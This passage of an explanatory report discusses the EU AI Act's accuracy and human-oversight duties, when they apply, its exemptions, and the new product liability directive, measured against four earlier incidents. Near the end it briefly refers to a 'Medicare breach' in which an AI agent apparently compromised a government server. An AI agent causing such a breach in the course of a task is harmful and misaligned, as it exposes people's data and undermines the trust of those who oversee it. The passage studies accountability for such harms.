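None of the articles sets a numerical threshold. "Appropriate" accuracy is presumably lower for a system that sorts job applications than for one that controls a gas supply, and technical standards have to supply the detail. Article 14 also depends on people intervening when they have the means to do so, but the Uber employee had a brake pedal and did not use it in time.

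The Act as passed applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. As of December 2026, providers in the first group are bound only if the postponement didn't become law in time, and providers in the second group aren't yet bound under either timetable.

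Even in full force, the three articles wouldn't directly govern any of the four cases. Kshirsagar lists autonomous vehicles among the Act's high-risk systems, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to the separate laws on those products. The Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, and that exemption would probably have covered OpenAI's agent. It also excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as the medical officer's vehicle.

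### Who pays afterwards

A new EU directive on product liability covers who pays when a product causes harm, even when precautions were taken. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

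Opacity would normally help the manufacturer, because a victim can't easily show what went wrong inside a neural network. The directive partly removes this advantage by allowing a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good action logs, which put them in a better position in court.

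The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files. It would do little about the Medicare breach, where the agent injured nobody and a government owned the server. In such cases, the cost to the developer has to come from somewhere else, such as Australia's planned penalties for late reporting. Without such penalties, $L$ would be close to zero for a developer deciding whether to check its agents' work.
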